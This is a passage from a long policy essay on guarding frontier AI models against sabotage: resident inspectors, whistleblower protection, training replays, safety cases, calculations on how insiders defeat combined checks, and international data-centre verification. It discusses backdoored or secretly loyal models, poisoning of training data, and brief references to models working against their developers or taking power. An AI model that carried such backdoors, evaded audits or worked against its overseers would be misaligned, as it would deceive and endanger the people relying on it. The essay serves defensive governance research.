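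Former employees told the British committee that commercial pressure, contractual restrictions and financial incentives discourage people from raising concerns. A law against dismissing whistleblowers would solve only part of this problem. The law should also override confidentiality agreements, stop companies from taking away shares employees have earned, and let staff go straight to the resident inspectors instead of the company's lawyers. Anthropic's draft bill would require developers to protect whistleblowers, and Mitch and colleagues include both reporting channels and protection in their government-enforced regime.

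This safeguard may weaken as AI agents take over engineering work. An executive who could give the task to an agent might need only one accomplice or none. The regulator would then depend more on records of people's instructions to agents, and these records should go to an outside body as they are made.

### Scarce experts, captured auditors and box-ticking

Few people can spot something wrong in a frontier developer's training code, and most of them already work for developers. British regulators told MPs in February 2026 that their main constraint was money. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* reports that the Equality and Human Rights Commission's budget has stayed at £17.1 million since 2012, equivalent to a 35% cut. Those regulators were discussing discrimination and other rights harms, but new powers over training would be just as ineffective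 without staff to use them.

The small number of companies helps. Suppose six developers each had 25 resident inspectors and a central laboratory employed another 100 people. At $500,000 each, including overheads, the 250 staff would cost $125 million a year, or about $21 million per developer. A levy could pay for that. Hiring 250 suitable people would be harder than finding the money, at least in the first few years. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditing firms could form consortia and automate parts of their procedures. But Representative Josh Gottheimer, who introduced the American AI Security Act, argues that outside firms lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews.

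Inspectors and auditors may also become too close to the companies they watch. An auditor that depends on one developer's fees has a reason not to upset it, and an inspector may hope to work for a company they inspect. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties, accept standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient firm, and wait before moving between auditing and industry. They also propose a non-profit body to oversee the auditors, with the power to withdraw accreditation. A regulator could go further by collecting the fees itself and assigning the auditors. It should also move its own inspectors between companies every few years, even though a new inspector will know less about how the company works.

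Inspections are more likely to fail through box-ticking than through corruption. A company can have a policy on data filters and a signed form for every dataset even though its filter misses most poisoned data. Brundage and colleagues share this worry, and would let auditors choose their own tests instead of confirming the ones the company prefers. The best remedy is probably to test the controls in use. Inspectors could plant harmless samples, as in the filter tests described earlier, but without warning the company, and check whether anyone removes them before training. Inspectors should give a failure on this test more weight than any number of completed forms.

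### Inspectors as a new way in

Every inspector is another person whom a foreign intelligence service could recruit. Suppose each has a 0.5% chance of being recruited in a given year. With 25 inspectors at one company, the chance that at least one is recruited that year is about 12%. If all 150 resident inspectors had access to all six companies, the chance would be about 53% for every company. These figures are invented, but they illustrate a good reason to limit each team's access to its own company.

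Brundage and colleagues would keep the most sensitive material on the company's premises, where only some of the auditors could see it, under a strict confidentiality agreement. AI tools could summarise other material that is too sensitive to share. They point out that companies already show confidential information to financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers. The comparison is fair for trade secrets, but a frontier model's weights would be more valuable to a hostile state than most company accounts. The Hawley–Blumenthal approach, in which developers hand their weights to a government department, looks riskier than having inspectors examine the weights where they are kept.

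The risk of sabotage depends more on what inspectors can change than on what they can see. They should be able to read data, logs and weights but never edit them. When they plant test examples, a second person should confirm before training starts that every example has been removed. The company should record everything inspectors do, just as the regulator records what the company's staff do.

### A government that sabotages the model

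An official who wanted to sabotage a model might be able to use legal powers instead of breaking in. Under the American AI Security Act, developers would generally have to implement the NSA's recommendations before releasing a model. Most of these would presumably be sensible, but an official could use a classified recommendation to request a hidden change, and the few people at the company who saw it might be forbidden to discuss it. The analyst Dean Ball has raised a related concern about the June executive order. In remarks that appear in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, Ball warns that classified testing could become a licensing system in practice, and he prefers mostly unclassified tests by a civilian agency.

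OpenAI has proposed a more limited role for government. Its June blueprint would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a civilian body, evaluate the most capable models and recommend safeguards without approving or blocking releases. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also asks governments to require developers to secure the systems they control. OpenAI has an obvious interest in avoiding a government veto over releases. Without a veto, officials would have less leverage over a developer, but nobody could stop a company that had sabotaged its own model from releasing it.

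Dividing the powers would be better. One body could set the standards, another could inspect, and a court could decide on any suspension longer than a few days. The British committee's plan partly divides them, since ministers would decide which risks are acceptable, AISI would supply technical evidence, and the new regulator would enforce the rules. Anthropic's draft goes further by letting only a federal judge halt a model. That would be too slow if a sabotaged model were already causing damage, but it would work well as a check on longer suspensions.

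The law should also forbid agencies from ordering secret changes to a model that other people use. An agency could have a special version for its own work, with its own declared purpose and record. If officials asked for anything else, the developer should be free to refuse and to tell a court or a legislative committee with the necessary clearances. Inspectors from an allied country could hold a second copy of the dataset fingerprints and checkpoint hashes, so that no single government could falsify the record of a training run.

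These protections depend on institutions that a determined government might control. If the same people directed the regulator, the intelligence agencies and the courts, a domestic licensing regime could help them sabotage every model it covered. Employees might still speak out at great personal risk, and foreign customers might notice differences between these models and ones trained elsewhere.

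## How much assurance the measures give together

A regulator deciding whether to approve a model would have inspection reports, data records, replay results and audit findings, and each would leave some doubt. Safety-critical industries combine such evidence in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a particular context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) takes "safe enough" to mean that the risk isn't unacceptable. A safety case therefore doesn't provide certainty, so somebody has to decide beforehand how much risk to accept.

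### The argument for one model

For sabotage, the main claim might be that the chance that anyone has sabotaged the model is low enough for its declared use. The developer would support the claim with several premises, and the regulator would look for one that fails.

| Premise | Measures that support it | What still rests on trust |
|---|---|---|
| The declared purpose and training process are legitimate | Licence application, published purpose, outside approval of exceptions | Executives and officials haven't agreed on a hidden purpose |
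| The approved data and code contain nothing harmful | Source records, filters, planted test samples, second approvers | Reviewers are honest, and filters catch unfamiliar attacks |
| Nobody changed the data or code after approval | Hashes, write-once storage, logs held outside the company | Whoever computed the first hashes was honest |
| The approved data and code produced these weights | Checkpoint hashes, replays | The segments nobody replayed were honest too |
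| The compilers, chips and earlier models were clean | Wheeler's compiler test, chips from a second maker, a reviewing model from another lineage | The same attacker didn't reach both sources |
| The model in use is the approved one | Attestation, checks on real conversations | The chips have kept their keys secret |
| An audit would probably have found hidden behaviour | Output tests, probes, comparison of checkpoints | Real sabotage resembles what auditors have practised on |

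If the first six premises are all true, nobody has sabotaged the model. The audit is a backup that might catch a problem when one of the others is false. Without the audit, the chance that the argument fails is at most the sum of the chances that each premise is false:

P(at least one is false) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + p₆

Suppose inspectors estimate a 10% chance that the approved data contains planted material and a 0.1% chance that each of the other five premises is false. The chance that at least one premise is false is then at most 10.5%, and making the replays perfect would lower that limit by only 0.1 percentage points. The supplier case would fail at the premise about approved data even if all the hashes and replays matched.

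Actual safety cases can be less tidy than this. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a team that began with a few dozen small claims instead of three big ones. The team then wrote a couple of pages on each of nine ways harm might occur, explaining why the evidence showed a low risk. A sabotage case could also address each route separately, from poisoned web pages to an order from the chief executive.

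Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party can't reproduce the check under similar conditions, or if the evidence is of the wrong kind to support the claim. This is a useful test for each premise, though a fragile claim may still be true. The claim that a dataset hasn't changed since approval isn't fragile, because an inspector with the files can hash them again. The claim that no executive gave an improper order is fragile if it rests only on the company's word.

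### OpenAI's safety cases

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run can continue. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

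Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, describes how the process would work. Once the safety case is finished, a colleague looks for holes in it and writes a dissent with a separate estimate of the risk. The training team must respond, and then senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case. Any one of them can stop the run. If staff find a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, the company must begin pausing the affected training.

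OpenAI's guidelines don't appear to cover sabotage. They deal with models that misbehave because of how OpenAI trained them. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the dataset reviews are meant to avoid rewarding models for cheating, and the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to deployment. Neither article mentions insiders, backdoors or tampering with weights.

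Some of the measures would help anyway. Write-once storage for agents' transcripts would preserve evidence for an investigation, and the colleague who writes the dissent could try to think of a form of sabotage the case would miss. The vetoes would help less, because leaders can use them only against problems they know about, and the leaders presumably all answer to the same chief executive.

In November 2026 OpenAI also agreed to let four outside organisations examine checkpoints, source code and training data, to complement its safety cases. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that one of them, Apollo Research, will place a team of six at the company for four months. The team will assess whether training encouraged models to work against their developers, whether strong tests can provoke this, whether models have tried it in internal use, and whether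 their reasoning would reveal it. These questions all concern the model's own conduct. Assessors with this access could also check whether a person had tampered with the training, and a regulator should make sure they do.

Apollo's terms with OpenAI would be a problem if an executive were suspected of sabotage. Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo is allowed to say that OpenAI refused to confirm something, but staff testimony could be most of the evidence in such a case.

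Mowshowitz doubts that following all the guidelines would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, he also worries about relying on a list of risks. This worry applies even more to sabotage, because an attacker will look for whatever the list omits.

### Combining three checks

A calculation with invented inputs shows how much several imperfect checks can achieve together. Suppose there is a 5% chance that someone has sabotaged a model. If so, a data review would catch the sabotage 50% of the time, a replay 80% and an audit of the finished model 40%. The calculation also assumes that the three checks work independently and never raise false alarms.

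The chance that all three miss the sabotage is

0.5 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.06

If all three come back clean, the chance that the model is sabotaged is

(0.05 × 0.06) / (0.05 × 0.06 + 0.95) ≈ 0.3%

Three mediocre checks have reduced the doubt by a factor of about 16, which is an encouraging result. But now suppose that in 20% of sabotage cases, an insider can defeat all three checks. The chance of a miss becomes

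0.2 + 0.8 × 0.06 = 0.248

and the chance of sabotage after three clean results rises to about 1.3%, four times as high. The table shows what happens if the regulator then tries to improve on this.

| Situation | Chance of sabotage after clean results |
|---|---|
| Three independent checks | 0.3% |
| An insider can defeat all three in 20% of cases | 1.3% |
| The same, with a fourth check that catches 80% but that the insider can also defeat | 1.1% |
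| The same insider, with checks that catch everything else | 1.0% |
| The original three checks and the same insider, with an outside check that catches 50% and that the insider can't influence | 0.6% |

A rather poor check that the insider can't reach does more good than perfecting all the ones he can.

### Why shared causes dominate

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event disables several safeguards at once. In the example, the insider accounts for about four fifths of the sabotage that gets through, so improving the individual checks affects only the remaining fifth.

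A single executive, intruder or backdoored model could compromise several measures at once. An executive might control the data team, the replay machines and the auditors' access. An intruder with an administrator's account might be able to alter several sets of results. If the same base model filters the data, grades the answers and assists the auditors, a backdoor in it could affect all three tasks.

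OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several layers of protection, so that if one fails, others can prevent or limit harm. This works only to the extent that the layers fail independently. Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați*, a Romanian summary of a Reuters investigation, gives some reason to doubt that they do. People familiar with the company told Reuters that researchers often modified internal testing tools without a rigorous security check of every change. Someone who could alter those tools might affect every test that used them. OpenAI says that separate systems protect its most sensitive projects and that the shared code store doesn't contain model weights.

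According to the same article, an OpenAI engineer was arrested in October on an accusation of hiding a recording device in a conference room meant for executives. He hasn't been convicted, and the article includes no claim that he altered a model. Still, any assumption about staff depends on vetting that might fail.

Checks can also fail together without anyone deliberately defeating them, because sabotage that is hard to find in one way is often hard to find in others. Suppose half of all sabotage is crude, and the three checks catch 90%, 100% and 70% of it. The other half is careful, and they catch 10%, 60% and 10% of it. The averages are still 50%, 80% and 40%, but 16% of sabotage now gets past all three checks instead of 6%. The chance that a model with clean results is sabotaged is then about 0.8%, even with no insider.

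A regulator could look for shared causes of failure with fairly little effort. Inspectors would list the people, accounts, software, chips and suppliers that each check relies on, then see which appear on more than one list. They should start with anyone who could change the results of every check.

### Why the inputs are hard to measure

The 5% starting figure is the least certain. Banerjee and Aarne count Pliny's backdoor in DeepSeek R1 as a real attack, but Banerjee's solo essay gives a conflicting account. Nobody could estimate a rate from one disputed case. If inspectors had examined 50 frontier models perfectly and found no sabotage, they could conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate was below about 6%. In the example with the insider, a starting figure of 1% gives a final chance of about 0.25%, and 20% gives 5.8%.

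Catch rates are easier to measure, at least for known attacks. If a test team plants 100 examples and a filter catches 80, the true rate for examples of that kind probably lies between 71% and 87%. But a saboteur may use a kind the team didn't test. In *AuditBench*, the auditing agent's success rate fell by more than half when researchers trained the hidden behaviour in a different way.

The hardest figure to estimate is how often someone could defeat all the checks. Banerjee and Aarne recommend exercises in which teams from US intelligence agencies attack developers' infrastructure and private security companies try to poison frontier models. These would give a regulator some data about technical weaknesses, but little about whether a chief executive could persuade his staff to cooperate, because people might behave differently once a real order came with a threat to their jobs.

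The assumption of no false alarms is also optimistic. If each check wrongly flagged 10% of clean models, 27% of clean models would fail at least one check. With the insider in the example, about seven in eight flagged models would be clean. Inspectors would need time to investigate every alarm, or they would start to ignore them.

The calculation's 1.3% result depends on guesses, but a check that the insider can't reach has an advantage across a wide range of inputs. The calculation is therefore more useful for deciding which check to improve than for certifying a model.

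### Aviation, verified software and nuclear weapons

Other industries aim for far smaller risks. Aviation authorities require any failure that could destroy an airliner to be "extremely improbable", which engineers usually take to mean less than one in a billion per flight hour. Duplicating systems helps meet this standard. If three systems each fail once in 1,000 hours, and they fail independently, all three will fail in the same hour only once in a billion hours. Because the failures may not be independent, engineers also look for shared causes, such as a single power supply or a burst tyre that could cut several cables.

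Testing alone can't confirm such a low rate. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that when a program has run for a long time without failing, an observer with no other evidence can expect only about an even chance that it will run that long again without failing. By the earlier formula for clean tests, showing with 95% confidence that a program fails less than once in a billion hours would take three billion hours of testing without a failure. That is about 340,000 years on one machine, or 340 years on 1,000 machines. Littlewood and Strigini argue that other evidence, such as good development methods or experience with similar programs, can't make up for so much missing testing.

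Their argument assumes that the tests resemble real use. A saboteur can choose a trigger that testers are unlikely to type, so even 340,000 years of clean tests might not include it. Aviation's practice of looking for shared causes is useful against sabotage, but its probabilities don't apply, because a burst tyre hits cables by chance, whereas an attacker chooses the weakest route. If checks on three routes catch 95%, 90% and 30% of attempts, the average is about 72%, but an attacker who knows these figures will choose the route where only 30% are caught.

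Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program meets its specification. It protects better against an intelligent attacker because a proof can cover every possible input, including the ones an attacker would choose. The best-known example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel (the core program that controls a computer's hardware). In 2009 its developers announced a proof that about 8,700 lines of code met their specification. The original proof assumed that the compiler and processor worked correctly, so Thompson's objection to trusting a compiler still applied.

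Frontier models are far larger. There is also nothing definite to prove, because nobody knows how to write a mathematical specification of "has no secret loyalty". Developers could instead verify the small programs that other checks depend on, such as those that hash files, compare replays or load approved weights. This seems well worth the effort, since a proof would rule out a backdoor in such a program's code, provided the specification excluded it.

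Nuclear weapons are perhaps the closest comparison, because their designers must consider both accidents and hostile people. US criteria from 1968 limit the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion to one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and one in a million in an accident. A "strong link" blocks the electricity that would fire the weapon unless it receives a signal that an accident is very unlikely to produce by chance. A "weak link" fails early in a fire, which disables the weapon before the heat can destroy the strong link.

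Those limits apply to accidents. The armed forces guard against deliberate misuse with coded locks, continuous vetting of staff and a rule that nobody may be alone with a weapon. A strict AI regime would use very similar controls. It could also copy the weak link by making every server refuse to load a model if an approval is missing or a check has failed. But a nuclear weapon can serve its purpose while locked for its whole life, whereas a frontier model has to accept text from millions of strangers every day.

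### Four views of what is achievable

A regulator can have guarantees if it asks narrow enough questions, such as whether a file's hash still matches the approved one. Such guarantees are valuable because they close off whole routes of attack. But officials or customers may mistake "these are the approved weights" for "these weights are safe".

Banerjee and Aarne accept that certainty may never be possible. They recommend securing the infrastructure and auditing both the data and the model, but consider all of these measures underdeveloped. They would also monitor deployed models and block harmful actions, as a last protection if sabotage has escaped every earlier check.

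The acceptable chance of sabotage depends on what the model does. In a fictional scenario by Banerjee and Aarne, Chinese intelligence has backdoored a coding agent that people use to write most new software in 2028. Researchers discover the backdoor after nine months, and by then nobody can tell safe code from compromised code. The scenario shows why a 1% chance of sabotage might be acceptable in a model that drafts advertisements but far too high in one that writes software for banks and the armed forces.

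Seth and Sankarapu are more worried about the evidence regulators accept. They compared the access to a model that outside evaluators would need to support legal claims about it with the access they get. In each of their seven main cases, which include the EU AI Act and SB 53, evaluators had too little access to support at least one of the claims. They suspect the gap will persist, because speed, competition between countries and convenience all favour simple tests of outputs, which can't rule out a hidden objective.

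They want evaluators to have access to a model's internals, but accept that the methods aren't mature enough to settle the matter. They cite an experiment in which probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. Even at those impressive rates, if a model gave a million answers and only 100 were deceptive, the probe would flag about 10,000 honest answers along with nearly all the deceptive ones. Their argument against relying on outputs is strong, and it also counts against relying on any single kind of internal evidence.

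The most hopeful view is that imperfect checks can be enough if they deter most saboteurs. In the invented example, even with the insider, a saboteur faces a 75% chance of being caught. If that deterred four out of five potential saboteurs of every kind, it would reduce the risk more than any improvement to the three checks could. The starting chance of sabotage would fall from 5% to 1%, and the chance after clean results would fall to about 0.25%.

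But deterrence has little effect on an insider who knows he can defeat the checks. If it stops four fifths of the other saboteurs and none of these insiders, the final chance falls only from 1.3% to 1.1%. Deterrence therefore has the same weakness as the checks. Evidence that insiders can't control and witnesses they can't silence would strengthen both.

### Which claims deserve the most confidence

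The table ranks the claims a regulator might want to make, starting with the one it could support best. The ratings assume a strict regime with competent inspectors.

| Claim | Achievable assurance | Main condition or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has changed the dataset since approval | Close to a guarantee | An outsider has to compute the first hash |
| This server loaded the approved weights | Close to a guarantee against remote attackers, lower against the data centre's owner | The chip must keep its key secret |
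| The declared data and code produced these weights | High if exact replay works at frontier scale, moderate until then | Replays with a tolerance can miss small changes |
| The model has no large, constant bias on a known subject | Fairly high | Inspectors have to know what an unbiased answer looks like |
| No employee acting alone altered the post-training data | Fairly high | The second approver has to read the changes |
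| No outsider planted a backdoor through public data | Low | A few hundred documents may be enough |
| No state or chief executive with accomplices gave the model a backdoor or secret loyalty | Lowest | They may control several checks at once |

The claim that a model is unsabotaged includes all of these, so a regulator can't be more confident in it than in the last row. Low assurance doesn't mean sabotage is likely. Perhaps no current model has a broad secret loyalty, since it isn't clear that anyone knows how to create one. But this reassurance will weaken as methods improve.

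Regulators should therefore approve separate claims about a model instead of giving it a single grade. Each approval would name the attackers it covers and the assumptions behind it. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse automatically when a key assumption no longer holds, because an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks. If a developer replaced the weights on a server, the approval for that server would lapse until inspectors measured it again, but the approval for the dataset would stand. If investigators learned that a data reviewer had secretly worked for a foreign government, the regulator would have to reopen the approvals of every model whose data that person had reviewed.

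## How political will changes the technical problems

Checking a model's integrity takes time, computing power and staff, and someone has to be willing to provide them. A company that won't accept a day's delay can still hash its datasets automatically, but it won't replay a training run. A government willing to wait ten years could demand far more checking, and the problems that remained would mostly be ones that money can't solve.

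### Greenblatt's five plans

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) describes five plans to stop misaligned AI from taking power from people. The plans are ordered by how much political will they need, and they differ mainly in how much time developers get for safety work.

Plan A relies on strong international cooperation, which gives developers about ten years to invest heavily in safety while AI advances slowly. In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years. In Plan C, the leading company spends its own lead of two to nine months on safety. In Plan D, the company offers very little support, so a small internal team does what it can with limited computing power. In Plan E, almost nobody is working on the problem, and the priority is to create more political will.

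Greenblatt estimates the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. He still thinks most effort should go into Plans C and D, which depend heavily on the staff and leaders of AI companies.

These percentages don't apply to sabotage. Extra time for research helps against accidental misalignment almost regardless of who provides it, but the risk of sabotage depends on who has power over the model. Plan B involves a government much more closely in AI development, and its officials could sabotage the model.

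The lead times are more useful because they limit which defences a developer can build. Nine months is too short to design a new chip or build a shielded data centre, but it might be long enough to move into an existing one, given the SL5 Task Force's six-month target. A developer's options once there is political will therefore depend partly on what it prepared beforehand.

The table shows how the plans apply to sabotage and adds a level for disclosure laws. The delays for Plans A, B and C are Greenblatt's. The other delays and the overheads are rough judgements.

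| Level of will | Tolerable delay and overhead | Measures that become possible | Problems that mostly disappear | Problems that remain or appear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitments and a few concerned staff (Plan D) | Hours or days, under 1% | Automatic hashes and logs, planted filter samples | Unnoticed changes to stored files | Executives can switch the measures off |
| National disclosure laws | Days or weeks, about 1% | Hashes held by an outsider, incident reports, protection for witnesses | Companies quietly dropping commitments | A company can honestly describe weak protection |
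| A leading company spends its lead (Plan C) | Two to nine months, a few per cent | Full replay of fine-tuning, longer audits, a move to a prepared secure site | Most sabotage by a lone employee | The chief executive, and competitors that do less |
| National licensing with strong government backing (Plan B) | One to three years, 10% or more | Resident inspectors, replay of sampled pre-training segments, Level 5 sites | Companies refusing access | Hostile officials, and foreign developers outside the rules |
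| International agreement (Plan A) | About ten years, 100% or more | Full replay, near-total isolation, rebuilding from a clean base | Most commercial pressure to skip checks | Inherited sabotage, undetectable backdoors, rivals who keep secrets |

### Measures that don't slow engineers

The essay *Ten people on the inside* imagines a company that is careless about misalignment but employs about ten people who take it seriously. It argues that, if they were thoughtful, they could reduce the risk substantially on a minimal budget. This seems true of sabotage too, at least for measures that run without anyone having to think about them.

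If one processor can hash a gigabyte per second, for instance, 100 processors could hash the 400 terabytes of training text in the earlier example in about 67 minutes. Researchers could keep working in the meantime, and the cost would be negligible.

Requiring a second person to approve changes is harder. Suppose 500 researchers at a company each change a dataset twice a week, and each review takes 15 minutes. The reviews would take 250 hours a week, a little over 1% of the researchers' time. But if every change waited four hours for a reviewer, the delays would total 4,000 hours, or a fifth of their time. The real loss would be smaller because people can do other work while they wait, but engineers would probably still press managers to drop the rule. The concerned staff would do better to require approval only for the final version of each post-training dataset, with an automatic summary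 of the changes.

*Ten people on the inside* also recommends research that outsiders can hand over to the company, because more people who care about the problem will be outside the company than inside. To help prevent sabotage, outsiders might write free logging software that works with common training programs, or put together a collection of harmless test samples for data filters. A team of ten has little time to make such tools but could probably use them.

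These measures offer little protection against a chief executive, who can turn off the logging or dismiss the team. Keeping copies of the hashes outside the company would at least preserve evidence from before he intervened, and sending them takes almost no effort.

### Replay on three budgets

Replay is the clearest example of what more political will can achieve. The table uses the earlier example of a 100-day training run divided into 1,000 segments. It assumes that inspectors choose segments at random, each replay uses as much compute as the original segment, and replays are exact. The last column assumes that the inspectors' cluster is 1%, 10% or 100% as large as the developer's.

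| Extra computing | Segments replayed | Chance of finding one altered segment | Chance if ten are altered | Chance if 220 are altered | Time to replay one segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 1% | 10% | 92% | 10 days |
| 10% | 100 | 10% | 65% | Almost 100% | 1 day |
| 100% | 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 2.4 hours |

If somebody scattered 250 undeclared documents through the run at random, inspectors would face the case with 220 altered segments. They would probably detect that even with the smallest budget, as long as replays are exact. With the same budget, they would almost certainly miss a single edit to the weights, so a careful saboteur would make one change instead of many.

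With a 1% budget, inspectors should start with fine-tuning. If fine-tuning on fixed datasets used 0.5% of the run's computing power, they could replay all of it and still have enough left to replay five pre-training segments. Replaying those five would have a 71% chance of exposing the scattered documents. A company could accept this under Plan C or perhaps even Plan D, because a separate small cluster would do nearly all the work while training continued.

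A 10% budget mainly improves the odds of catching a saboteur who alters several segments. It also cuts the wait for the last replay before release from ten days to one, which may matter more to a company with a launch date.

The 100% budget might not provide certainty, because replaying training exactly adds overhead. At the overheads Srivastava and colleagues reported for exact replay across different types of chip, the slower training would use 20 to 40 percentage points of the budget, leaving enough to replay only about 35% to 62% of the segments. Using identical chips and software might avoid most of this overhead, but a flaw in the chips would then affect both runs.

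A full replay would also reproduce any poison in the approved data, so a regulator with this much computing power should probably not use all of it for replay. It could replay a third of the run on another manufacturer's chips and use some of the remaining computing power to repeat post-training stages without a particular supplier's data.

### What ten years could and couldn't fix

Extra time helps most with inherited sabotage. Rebuilding from a small base that people can check would leave a developer far behind its competitors, so no company would choose it during a race. If every developer had to stay below the same capability limit for several years, a team could build a clean model slowly and it would still be useful when finished.

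Extra time would help less with the limits of detection. Researchers would have years to improve their tools and re-audit stored models, but saboteurs could improve their methods in the same period. Goldwasser and colleagues' proofs would still apply to the kinds of model they cover. If someone extended the proofs to practical frontier models, spending more on audits of finished weights would achieve very little, and the regulator would have to rely almost entirely on the model's history.

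Isolation would be affordable too, although it would do nothing about poison that was already in the web text when developers collected it.

### Checking a rival's data centres

Under an international agreement, each side has to check the other without learning its secrets, a problem that national regulators mostly avoid. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, concludes that states could verify many AI agreements without speculative new technology, and that with serious effort they could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years. One scheme would require them to build special-purpose verification hardware and install it in the data centres.

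A working draft, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, describes how such a system might work with existing chips. It assumes the hardest case, in which each government is colluding with all its companies and has the best hackers in the world.

1. Devices on the data centre's network cables copy the traffic between machines and calculate hashes of it.
2. The rival receives the signed hashes, while the owner keeps the traffic itself.
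3. Later, the rival picks a random sample of hashes and asks the owner for the matching traffic.
4. The owner puts that traffic into a sealed set of computers with no outside connection.
5. Those computers check it against the agreement, for example by running the declared model again, and release only an answer in a format that both sides agreed beforehand.

Under the draft, neither country has to trust the other's chips, because several processors from different sources repeat the important calculations and the two sides compare the results. Guards, cameras and physical inspections protect the equipment, so its security doesn't depend on seals or signing keys alone. The system is meant to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%, and to take weeks or months to install.

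False alarms could be more dangerous here than in domestic regulation. Under the draft, the system would check millions of workloads a day. If it checked one million and an honest check failed once in ten million, there would be about 37 false alarms a year. Treating each one as cheating would soon destroy the agreement, but if governments routinely dismissed them as faults, they could miss real cheating. The draft therefore proposes that both sides agree in advance on a procedure for revealing more information step by step until they can tell a fault from a violation.

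Most of this work is about whether a rival is secretly training or using a forbidden model, but some of the evidence is also relevant to sabotage. The draft gives the example of a rule requiring developers to send hashes of every checkpoint and its training data to at least one independent body, a record that inspectors looking for sabotage also need.

A rival that finds sabotage may have no interest in exposing it. If Chinese inspectors discovered a backdoor in an American model, their government might prefer to keep quiet and use it, and American inspectors could do the same in China. Any agreement meant to protect integrity should therefore require that each check's result go automatically to both sides. The monitoring devices should also be physically unable to add anything to the traffic they copy, so that neither state can use them for sabotage.

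### Research transparency or a halt

Two detailed proposals assume roughly the political will of Greenblatt's Plan A but call for using it very differently. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. It is also subtitled "Plan A", and Greenblatt co-wrote it. The group offers the scenario as a recommendation rather than a prediction.

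In the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, project lead Daniel Kokotajlo explains the plan's four principles. Governments would prohibit a rapid "intelligence explosion" driven by automated AI research. Companies would publish what happens in their research data centres, including training methods, but keep conversations with customers private. Several companies in several countries would be allowed to reach similar capabilities. If the deal broke down, each side could destroy or disable data centres built after it was made.

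Publishing the research would greatly help integrity. An executive who wanted a model to be secretly loyal to him would have to hide this from thousands of outside readers as well as a few inspectors, and a dataset that rewarded such loyalty would be much harder to explain. Comparing developers' models would also remain useful if several developers were at the same level. The blog post *Introducing Plan A* adds that AI systems from other companies and countries would watch each model's actions.

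But publication could also help people who poison public data by letting them study the filters. Shared research would also make the developers less independent of each other. If common methods and data raised the shared risk in the earlier two-lineage calculation from 1% to 3%, the chance that both lineages were compromised would rise from about 1.25% to about 3.2%. A regulator could publish most of the research but keep some filters and planted samples secret, and require developers to use different sources for part of their data.

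The kill switches that a rival would control would also be an integrity risk, because each one is a foreign component inside a data centre. Each switch should be able to cut the power and do nothing else.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI, prefers to stop the development of superintelligence. In its *Summary* (2026), MIRI argues that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), sets out the full proposal, which would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. A coalition led by the United States and China would track AI chips and restrict research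 that leads towards superintelligence.

These limits would make it cheap to replay every new run in full. If a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations per second, the largest legal run would take about 29,000 chip-days. At $2 per chip-hour, a complete replay would cost about $1.4 million, compared with $140 million for a run 100 times larger. Because the agreement would let people keep using current AI, inspectors could also spend years examining models that no longer changed.

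However, fine-tuning would be a weak point. Training uses roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so fine-tuning a trillion-parameter model on 1,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each would take about 6 × 10¹⁸ operations. That is less than a thousandth of the monitoring threshold, but it might be enough to plant a backdoor in a model that millions of people already use. Thresholds designed to stop large runs would miss this, so the agreement would also need to require a record and approval for any change to a deployed model, however small.

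| Question | AI Futures Project's Plan A | MIRI agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Does frontier training continue? | Yes, under rising limits | No |
| What helps integrity most? | Outsiders can read the research | Inspectors can replay whole runs and re-audit old models |
| What new weakness appears? | Shared methods and visible defences | Small changes to existing models may escape the thresholds |

A halt is probably easier to inspect than Plan A if integrity is the only concern. Plan A protects better against a government that sabotages models itself, because it doesn't leave all the evidence with official inspectors.

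### Whether techniques and incidents create will

The cost of a technique can also affect political will, since politicians are more likely to require a check that adds 1% to the bill than one that doubles it. According to 80,000 Hours, the AI Futures Project expects verification to add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of a new data centre, plus a few billion dollars for the first hardware. If a public demonstration confirmed those figures, it would be harder to argue that verification is impossible. The technology isn't ready yet, though, and *Introducing Plan A* estimates that it needs another one to two years.

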